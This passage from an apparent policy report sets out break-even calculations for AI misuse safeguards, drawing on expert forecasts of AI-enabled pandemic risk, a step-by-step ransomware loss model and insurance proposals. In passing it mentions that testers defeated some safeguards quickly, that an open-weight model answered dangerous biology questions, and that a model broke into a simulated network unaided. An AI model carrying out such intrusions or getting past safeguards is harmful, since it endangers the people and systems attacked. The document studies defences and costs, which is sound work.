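Active Site's laboratory trial gave FRI a rare chance to check forecasts about biological risk against a result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were available. They asked how many novices would complete the three core tasks with and without AI.

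| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times too high, an error far too large to be due to chance. But the forecast ratio of 2.3 was within the trial's wide confidence interval. Virologists overestimated the novices most, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it is to learn. But their ratio was the closest to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42. There were only 17 virologists, so neither comparison is strong evidence about virologists in general.

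Parry and colleagues also asked how likely an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3%, the same as in the 2025 survey. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

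Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. If an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the $20 million classifier would have to remove 28% of the risk to break even at the lower figure, but only 0.14% at the higher one. The range was much narrower in the second survey, after respondents had also seen each other's forecasts.

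A median can also be the wrong number to use when calculating an expected loss. If five people answer 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3%, but the average is about 1.3%. An analyst who gives every opinion equal weight should use the average, which depends heavily on the highest estimate.

A forecast of this kind needs two further adjustments before it can be used as L. FRI counts accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused, and safeguards against misuse would prevent few of those. The forecasts also reflect whatever safeguards people expect in 2028, while L is the loss without the safeguard under review. If someone answers 0.3% because they expect a safeguard to halve the risk, their estimate of the risk without it is 0.6%.

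### Where the forecasts and trials disagree

The two surveys produced close estimates for similar scenarios. The 2025 experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Parry and colleagues' respondents put it at 1.3% if half of the participants in a future trial completed the core tasks.

The follow-up answers fit a simple model. The median risk estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if AI raised this to 25%, and 1.3% if half of them succeeded. Suppose that novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3%, that this part grows in proportion to their success rate, and that the other 0.2 points stay fixed. The risk would then be 0.7% for a fivefold increase in success and 1.2% for a tenfold one. On this reading, respondents attributed about two-thirds of the original risk to accidents, trained scientists and other sources that better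 help for novices would not affect.

The disagreement is over whether AI that scores well on a virology test would also help novices in the laboratory. The 2025 experts gave nearly the same forecast for AI that matched virologists on the test as for AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They seem to have assumed that AI capable of the first would be capable of something like the second. But when novices in the laboratory trial used models of about the same generation as o3, only 5% completed the core tasks. Novices gained much more from AI in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial. That result is closer to what the experts expected because the trial, like the virology test, tested knowledge without laboratory work.

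Neither trial refutes the forecast that risk will rise. The forecasts concern 2028, when models will be better, and cover attacks by anyone, including people who would attempt one only because AI was available. The laboratory trial held the models and the number of participants fixed and ended after eight weeks. Respondents expected 7% of AI users to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. A new trial with current models could show whether these estimates are too cautious, as the earlier forecasts of test scores were.

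### Estimating a cyberattack step by step

Cybercrime has a much longer record than biological attacks, so researchers can start with real losses and ask experts how AI would change them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Nine of the 20 researchers worked at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation.

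One of the nine is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The targets are companies with about 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues estimated that 700 affiliates carry out attacks with software from large ransomware groups, and that about 200 of these are gangs of around ten people. They assumed that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and lock the data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both break in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten gangs.

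An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. The table shows the calculation for the period before attackers made much use of AI and for two levels of AI assistance. "2025 AI" means AI with the best scores then available on two sets of hacking problems, and "stronger AI" means a model that can solve every problem in both.

| Quantity | Without AI | 2025 AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
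| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
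| Yearly loss | $102 million | $245 million | $555 million |

Murray and colleagues calculated the first column. The totals in the other two columns are products of their most likely values, holding constant the four steps for which they did not ask about AI. Most of the increase with 2025 AI comes from the higher chance of success.

A perfect safeguard on every suitable model could prevent only the $143 million in losses that 2025 AI adds, or 58% of the $245 million total. Murray and colleagues leave out safeguards and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, since determined attackers could usually get around the protections of the time. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If that chance were 50%, the added loss would fall to about $72 million. The chance would have to include access through any equally capable model.

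These totals are much less certain than the table suggests. Murray and colleagues' plausible range for the number of gangs is one to 40, and varying that input alone would put the first total anywhere from about $10 million to about $410 million. When they varied all the inputs in a simulation, the yearly loss with 2025 AI had a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion, and its most likely value was only $103 million. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

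The values with AI also came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five security specialists and estimated each input in turn. For the ransomware attack, nine human experts did the same exercise, discussed their answers and then revised them. They expected much larger increases in loss than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed on the chance of each step but disagreed on quantities such as the number of attackers. Some human answers were careless. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another expert gave the same answer for easy and hard problems.

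Breaking an attack into steps makes disagreements easier to locate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that doing so can help defenders find the bottleneck steps. But small errors compound when they are all in the same direction. An expert who overestimates attackers' chance of success by 10% at each of nine steps will overestimate their overall chance by a factor of 2.4. Murray and colleagues allow for this by taking all the inputs in each run of the simulation from one expert, which keeps an optimist's or pessimist's answers together.

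Changes in how people attack and defend can also raise or lower the estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which sets out a similar model, leaves out AI's help to defenders and so overstates the net harm. It also bases the number of extra attacks on past volumes, and that number could be far too low if AI runs attacks on its own. This concern is greater now that GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a hardened simulated network without human help. The paper recommends replacing its rough inputs with insurance claims, breach records and cyber-range results.

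### Prices for disasters that have not happened

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers had to price terrorism cover with little useful history to guide them. They used models like the one behind the border-document study. The US government also limited their losses through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the act, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses and pay the first part of any losses. The government pays most of the rest after a very large attack, and the Treasury can later recover money through surcharges on premiums.

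Since 2016 the Treasury has also used an annual exercise called a data call. As Carpenter describes in the August 2026 proposal, officials write a detailed scenario and insurers calculate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies where the plane crashes and how quickly the cloud service recovers. All but the smallest insurers must participate, and at least 90% respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

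Carpenter proposes a similar exercise for AI disasters. The insurers already have the staff and methods, and the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter accepts that an AI disaster could be global or set off other disasters, which would make it much harder to price than a bomb in one city. But Carpenter argues that many of the losses would resemble ones insurers already study, whether or not AI caused them, and that only a trial can show how well the exercise works.

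The data call would help with only half of L, because it covers what an attack would cost if it happened but not how likely it is. That is still useful, because a break-even analysis can solve for the likelihood. If a $20 million classifier removed 20% of the risk of a $240 billion attack, it would break even if the attack would otherwise happen once every 2,400 years. But insurers' losses depend on what their policies cover, so an analyst would have to add uninsured damage and the full value of lives lost.

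Carpenter also expects the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful if the exercise copies the Treasury's, because officials would choose the scenario and insurers would have to price it, however unlikely they thought it was. A large loss figure without a probability could easily increase alarm.

Actual insurance prices would reflect an estimate of the probability, but insurers are reluctant to offer large amounts of cover for AI. EconoFact attributes this partly to a lack of reliable data and cites a report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing loss figures. Such a database would help most with frequent, moderate losses and least with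 pandemics. Trout (2024) suggests that the government should insure developers itself, require them to participate, and set prices according to each developer's risk.

Another proposal would have investors take on the risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay extra interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. If investors demanded an extra 3% a year for a bond that would become worthless after an AI disaster, they would be estimating the yearly chance of such a disaster at no more than about 3%, since part of the extra interest would compensate them for bearing the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes charging developers more if an independent index rates their safety practices as weaker. The difference in price between two developers would then reflect the judgment of whoever compiled the index, and would be evidence of what safeguards achieve only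 if that judgment were based on such evidence.

### How reliable are forecasts of rare events?

Forecasters can show that they are well calibrated on common events, for example if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can run this check on epidemics that happen once in several hundred years. The chance of ten years without one is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a quiet decade would hardly help to choose between the two estimates.

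Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and their skill may not carry over to very small probabilities. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than experts did. The groups were closest on natural pathogens, for which they had a historical record to consult, with medians of 1% and 0.85%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes substantial disagreement about engineered pathogens but treats the tournament's forecasts as probably the best available.

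Experts read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors are likely to be correlated, and asking more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of 46 experts' forecasts is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. The narrower range in Parry and colleagues' second survey may therefore reflect experts moving towards the group as well as learning from the trial.

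Conditional forecasts are also hard to interpret because respondents may not hold everything else constant. Someone who imagines that AI has passed a virology test may also imagine that AI has improved at everything else, in which case the rise in their forecast does not measure the effect of that one ability. Similarly, someone who imagines that governments require DNA screening may also imagine that they spend more on vaccines and surveillance, or that a recent attack has frightened them. If so, the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% partly reflects these other differences.

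Incentives can bias experts' answers in either direction. A biosecurity researcher's funding may depend on people taking the threat seriously, while a developer benefits if customers and regulators believe that its safeguards work. Insurers lose money if they price cover too low and lose customers if they price it too high, but they face no such penalty for a bad estimate in a data call. Forecasting tournaments can reward accuracy only on questions that resolve in time for participants to receive the reward.

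Forecasts about the intermediate steps are easier to check. Experts expected AI to match virologists years later than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. The first error makes the risk look too small and the second makes it look too large, so an analyst cannot correct for both by moving every forecast in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer survey that includes forecasts of financial losses from cybercrime. Analysts will be able to score those forecasts much sooner than any forecast of a pandemic, and the scores could help them decide how much weight to give each group's estimates of cyber risk.

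## A worked calculation for four safeguards

Expert forecasts supply the last number needed for a complete calculation. The example is a hypothetical chat service that receives 2.5 billion requests a day, or about 910 billion a year. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that ChatGPT's users sent that many a day in mid-2025, when more than 700 million people used it each week. The largest services are probably bigger now, since BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had passed 1 billion active users by July 2026.

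The first safeguard is a narrow classifier for weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The table lists the inputs and their sources.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2.5 billion a day | Measured (ChatGPT, mid-2025) |
| False refusal rate | 0.05% | Measured (Claude, December 2025) |
| Loss per false refusal | $0.10, with $0.01 and $1 as alternatives | Assumed, with some survey evidence |
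| Cost of answering a request | 1 cent | Assumed |
| Classifier's computing | 0.83% of that cost | Calculated from two measurements |
| Staff | $50 million a year | Assumed (100 people at $500,000) |
| Yearly chance of an attack that AI adds | 1.2 percentage points | Forecast |
| Loss from an attack | $1 trillion | Assumed (100,000 deaths at $10 million each) |
| Share of the loss that passes through the service (g) | 0.5 | Assumed |
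| Share of attempts stopped (b) | 0.8 | Assumed, somewhat below laboratory results |
| Displacement (d) | 0.8 | Assumed |

The false refusal rate is the most reliable of these figures. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier on a month of real traffic without acting on its output, and counted the requests it would have refused. A few of those requests may have been harmful, so the true rate could be slightly lower.

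### The cost of the classifier

At 0.05%, the classifier blocks about 460 million legitimate requests a year. At 0.38%, the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for their 2025 classifiers, it would block about 3.5 billion. The 0.38% figure counts conversations rather than requests, so it is only a stand-in for a much broader classifier. In both cases, computing adds $76 million to the cost and staff add $50 million.

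| Loss per false refusal | Users' loss, narrow | Total cost, narrow | Users' loss, broad | Total cost, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $5 million | $130 million | $35 million | $160 million |
| $0.10 | $46 million | $171 million | $347 million | $472 million |
| $1 | $456 million | $582 million | $3.5 billion | $3.6 billion |

A survey helps indicate which row to use. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. In July 2025, the average user would have needed $98, or $116 billion a year across all users. Outlook Business reported at about that time that ChatGPT received roughly 330 million requests a day from the United States, or 120 billion a year. Dividing the annual dollar total by the annual number of requests gives 96 cents per request. The median user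 would have needed only about $3.40, which gives 3 cents per request.

As an average, 96 cents is too high because people also send requests to other services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several tools did not value them significantly more than people who used one, and suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. A weapons classifier mostly blocks scientists, who may lose more than the average user. At the $2 per false refusal used in the earlier examples, the narrow classifier would cost $1.04 billion a year.

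The value of a request may also have changed since 2025. By March 2026, the average value per user had risen to $124.50 a month and the median to about $11.40. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the total value at $183 billion a year in July 2026, but reports that the value per user had fallen slightly since March. Without a newer count of requests, nobody can tell whether each one is worth more or less than in 2025.

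### The critical risk reduction

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected AI that matched top virologists to add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. At $1 trillion per epidemic, the baseline loss L is $12 billion a year. L includes only the loss that AI adds, so R is a fraction of that added loss, and displacement means switching to another AI model.

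A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year must prevent about 8% of a $12 billion baseline loss to break even. If AI adds only 0.01 points, the baseline loss is $100 million, and the safeguard would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every attack. The table covers baseline losses between these two figures.

| Chance added by AI | Baseline loss | Narrow classifier ($171 million) | Broad classifier ($472 million) | $1 billion safeguard |
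|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | $12 billion | 1.4% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 points | $5 billion | 3.4% | 9.4% | 20% |
| 0.2 points | $2 billion | 8.6% | 24% | 50% |
| 0.1 points | $1 billion | 17% | 47% | 100% |
| 0.05 points | $500 million | 34% | 94% | Impossible |
| 0.01 points | $100 million | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The assumed values of g, b and d give the narrow classifier an R of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8%. R rises to 20% if only half of the blocked attackers succeed elsewhere, and falls to 2% if 95% do. A high displacement figure seems reasonable because one open-weight model answered nearly every dangerous biology question in tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also found that safeguards vary greatly between companies and that testers could defeat some of them quickly and cheaply.

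With an R of 8%, the narrow classifier saves $960 million a year in the top row, between five and six times its cost. It breaks even if AI adds 0.21 points. With an R of 2%, it passes only in the top row, and with 20% it passes in the first four. The $1 billion safeguard just fails in the top row at 8%. The narrow classifier would cost roughly as much if each false refusal cost scientists $2, so disagreement about that loss is enough to change whether the classifier passes, even with the highest of these baseline losses.

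### Rival estimates of the baseline loss

Forecasters who had seen the results of Active Site's laboratory trial put the total yearly risk of such an outbreak in 2028, from all human causes, at 0.2%. If they are right, AI cannot add more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk. To break even, the narrow classifier would then have to remove at least 8.6% of the loss, slightly more than the assumed 8%. But their estimate takes into account the safeguards they expect by then, so the risk without those safeguards would be higher.

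A more detailed estimate, in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), supports the opposite conclusion. Righetti multiplied the number of people at different levels of training by the shares who would want to try, could make a virus and could escape detection, and by the chance that the virus would spread. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza and helped them plan an attack, Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, before any safeguards.

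That increase of 0.9 points is smaller than the 1.2 points above, but Righetti expects an epidemic to kill an average of 2.5 million people instead of 100,000. The result is 12,000 extra deaths a year, worth about $100 billion at $8.75 million each. The 12,000 may be too low for a break-even calculation because it seems to be a simulation's median instead of its average. Multiplying 0.9% by 2.5 million gives 22,500 deaths.

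Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their estimates are only partly independent of it. Righetti's estimate of 1.05% has a range of 0.15% to nearly 13%.

Much of this uncertainty concerns how many people would attempt an attack. In Righetti's model, raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who attempt an attack to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes raises expected deaths above 100,000 a year. The laboratory trial found no clear evidence that 2025 models gave novices an ability close to what Righetti assumes.

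If the loss is $100 billion, the narrow classifier would break even by removing 0.17% of it, which almost any working safeguard could do. The critical risk reduction therefore depends less on the classifier than on whether the analyst uses the later forecasters' figure of 0.2% or Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths.

### The inputs that change the verdict

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values. With every input at its starting value, the narrow classifier saves $5.60 for every dollar it costs, and it would lose money if that figure fell below $1.

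| Input | Range | Saving per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack that AI adds | 0.01 to 1.2 points | $0.05 to $5.60 |
| Deaths in an attack | 100,000 to 2.5 million | $5.60 to $140 |
| Displacement | 0.95 to 0.5 | $1.40 to $14 |
| Loss per false refusal | $4.20 to $0.01 | $0.47 to $7.37 |
| Computing, as a share of the cost of answering | 23.7% to 0.83% | $0.43 to $5.60 |
| False refusal rate | 0.38% to 0.05% | $2.03 to $5.60 |
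| Staff | $200 million to $50 million | $2.99 to $5.60 |

The added chance of an attack affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 120, and nobody can measure it directly. The cost of computing can also change whether a safeguard breaks even, but developers have largely solved that problem by building cheaper classifiers.

The loss per false refusal deserves more attention because developers could measure it. The classifier breaks even at a loss of $1.83 per false refusal, well below the earlier estimate of $4.20 based on users' lost time. Surveying a few thousand blocked users to measure this loss would cost very little compared with the $171 million classifier.

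Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of changing several together. The classifier still covers its cost if only displacement is high. But if displacement is 0.95 and AI adds only 0.2 points, the classifier saves $40 million a year, less than a quarter of its cost.

### When a narrower classifier is better

With the starting values, both classifiers pass the break-even test. Suppose the broad one stops 90% of attempts instead of 80%, which raises R from 8% to 9%. It then prevents $120 million more in losses a year than the narrow one, but it also blocks 3 billion more legitimate requests, which costs users $301 million at 10 cents each. The narrow classifier is therefore better by $181 million a year.

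The broad classifier would be the worse choice even if it stopped every attempt, because displacement limits the value of each extra block. It becomes the better choice if a false refusal costs less than 4 cents or if the baseline loss exceeds $30 billion. Someone who accepts Righetti's estimate should therefore prefer the broad classifier, at least for subjects relevant to an epidemic.

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model can also make a broad classifier worthwhile. If the weaker model's answers preserve 90% of the value to honest users, the classifier's extra cost falls from $301 million to $30 million. The weaker model may also help attackers, but the broad classifier is still worthwhile if it keeps more than a quarter of its extra $120 million benefit.

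### Refusal training, identity checks and red-teaming

Refusal training costs little to run, so suppose it costs $20 million a year and causes as many false refusals as the narrow classifier, for a total of $66 million. Refusal training alone stopped few of the automated attacks in Sharma and colleagues' tests, but it can still deter people who ask for harmful help without trying to get around a refusal. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models, where a skilled user can remove the safeguards. They can still be worth keeping if the benefit of deterring casual misuse outweighs the harm from delaying defenders and any other lost benefits.

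If refusal training stops 20% of attempts, weighted by loss, R is 2% and the saving is $240 million. But the narrow classifier stops many of the same attempts. For a service that already has it, refusal training would stop another 4% of attempts and save $48 million, less than refusal training costs. Refusal training also covers computer attacks, fraud and other harms that a weapons classifier does not, so counting only the epidemic understates its value.

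Identity checks for all users fail the break-even test badly. Vetting would cost $5 per person and take 20 minutes of the user's time, worth $10, so checking 700 million people would cost $10.5 billion. Even with that cost spread over three years, the checks would have to reduce risk by 29% to break even.

Verifying only the people who want access to sensitive subjects is far cheaper. Suppose a million people apply each year at $15 each, and those who go without access lose another $10 million, for a total cost of $25 million. If the check eliminates 80% of the classifier's false refusals, users gain $36 million. If verified attackers undo 1% of the classifier's benefit, society loses almost $10 million. The check then barely breaks even, and it would be a net loss if attackers undid more than 1.2% of the benefit. If each false refusal were valued at $1, that threshold would rise to 35%.

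Red-teaming protects the classifier's $960 million benefit. Suppose, as before, that there is a 20% chance each year of a weakness that would halve the benefit for six months, and that testers find it half the time. Testing would then save an expected $24 million a year. A $10 million programme could pay for 50,000 hours of testing at $100 an hour and leave $5 million for staff and repairs.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Yearly saving | Saving per dollar | Saving per dollar if a false refusal costs $1 |
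|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow classifier | $171 million | $960 million | $5.60 | $1.65 |
| Refusal training, without a classifier | $66 million | $240 million | $3.66 | $0.50 |
| Red-teaming the classifier | $10 million | $24 million | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Identity check for sensitive access | $35 million | $36 million | $1.05 | $10.55 |

The ranking in the fourth column depends heavily on the price of a false refusal. At $1 per false refusal, the identity check moves from last to first and refusal training no longer breaks even. The costs of the last three safeguards are almost entirely assumptions, since developers do not publish what they spend on vetting, training or testing. Cutting one safeguard because it ranks below another here would be a mistake, particularly since the last two have value only if the service has a classifier.

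The red-teaming programme and the identity check also respond differently to a change in the baseline loss. If that loss fell to $2 billion, the red-teaming programme would save only $4 million, because the classifier it protects would be less valuable. The identity check would do better than before, because its main benefit is restoring access, and attackers who passed it would do less harm.

### Frequent, smaller harms

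Fraud is common enough that cases can be counted. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $40,000 per complaint. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau thinks the true total could be higher. The bureau confirmed AI use in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion that victims lost to investment scams. But criminals would have committed some of these frauds without AI, so $893 million could also overstate the losses AI added.

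With L at $893 million, a fraud classifier that cost as much as the narrow weapons classifier would have to remove 19% of the loss to break even. That seems unachievable, because a fraudster's requests often look like ordinary writing and most AI models can produce a convincing message. R is 1.5% and the saving is $13 million if half of the loss passes through the service, the classifier stops 30% of attempts, and 90% of the stopped attempts succeed elsewhere. At that R, the classifier would break even only if L were $11 billion, more than half of what Americans reported losing to all internet crime that year. Including losses in other countries would raise L, but probably not by the required factor of 13.

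Defences outside the model look more promising because they work whichever model the criminal used. Since 2024 the FBI has identified people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams and warned them. By its own count, it has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million, or roughly $60,000 per victim. Banks could also intervene in business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, puts 2025 losses from this fraud at $3 billion.

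For a small service, preventing even a few incidents can justify the cost of a defence. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes protections for government chatbots that would add $1,100 to $5,500 a month to the costs of a service with 100,000 queries. They break even by preventing one $10,000 incident every two to nine months, or one $100,000 incident every 18 to 91 months. The paper describes this as easy to achieve because attacks on undefended systems succeed more than 90% of the time. The success rate doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't measure how many attacks occur or how much damage each one does. A city could instead check its own records of complaints and legal claims, but no comparable records exist for pandemics.

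### The company's answer and society's

The company bears little of the cost of a false refusal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that AI tools were worth $172 billion a year to American users in early 2026. The main companies' consumer revenue worldwide was about $14 billion in 2025, so revenue is at most about 8% of what users gain. If the company also loses about 8% of what its users lose when a request is blocked, the narrow classifier costs it about $129 million a year instead of $171 million.

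The company's share of the benefit may be smaller still, because no company could pay for a $1 trillion disaster. Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). If a company expected to bear 5% of the loss, the classifier would save it $48 million a year, much less than the classifier costs. The company would have to expect to bear about 13% of the loss to break even, while society gains $789 million a year from the same classifier.

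A company can also choose too much protection. The broad classifier's extra refusals cost users $301 million a year but the company only about $24 million. If the company expected to bear more than about a fifth of the losses from an attack, or feared the government would shut the service down, it would prefer the broad classifier even though society would be better off with the narrow one.

Delaying a release to test a safeguard widens the gap between the cost to the company and the cost to society, because the company may lose revenue to competitors, and most of that revenue would not be a loss to society. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic, in its filing, ties its success to having the best models and acknowledges that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Investors who care mainly about revenue would push the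 company towards a shorter delay.

### Values missing from the sum

Counting the loss of privacy could easily change the result. Classifiers and account monitoring work better when a company keeps conversations and staff can read them, but the cost above includes nothing for users who dislike this. If each of the 700 million users would pay 2 cents a month to avoid it, the loss would be $168 million a year, which would double the cost of the narrow classifier.

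Researchers can estimate such values from people's choices. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), respondents repeatedly chose between hypothetical AI plans that differed in price, sponsored content, human review of conversations and use of data for training. The cost formula uses the extra amount people would pay for a plan without human review.

Adding up everyone's losses doesn't show how fairly they are distributed. The narrow classifier's false refusals cost users $46 million a year, or 7 cents each if the losses are spread evenly. If the losses all fall on a million biologists, each loses $46 and gets about 460 refusals a year. Listing losses by group would show this difference, although people would still disagree about how much inequality to accept.

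A safeguard's effect on trust could add to its costs or its benefits. If frequent refusals led 1% of American users to give up AI, those users would lose about $1.7 billion a year, ten times the classifier's cost. But an AI-assisted attack could drive away many more people or lead governments to restrict useful systems, and a safeguard that prevented the attack would also prevent those losses. There are no reliable estimates of either effect.

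Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open while waiting for better information. A developer can start with a broad classifier and relax it after further tests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it cannot take back dangerous answers or recall open weights. Using the broad classifier for the first two months would leave society about $30 million worse off on the starting values. That would be worthwhile if those two months had more than a 3% chance of revealing a danger that would otherwise have caused $1 billion in irreversible harm. The option is worth much less if the developer never gets round to relaxing the classifier.
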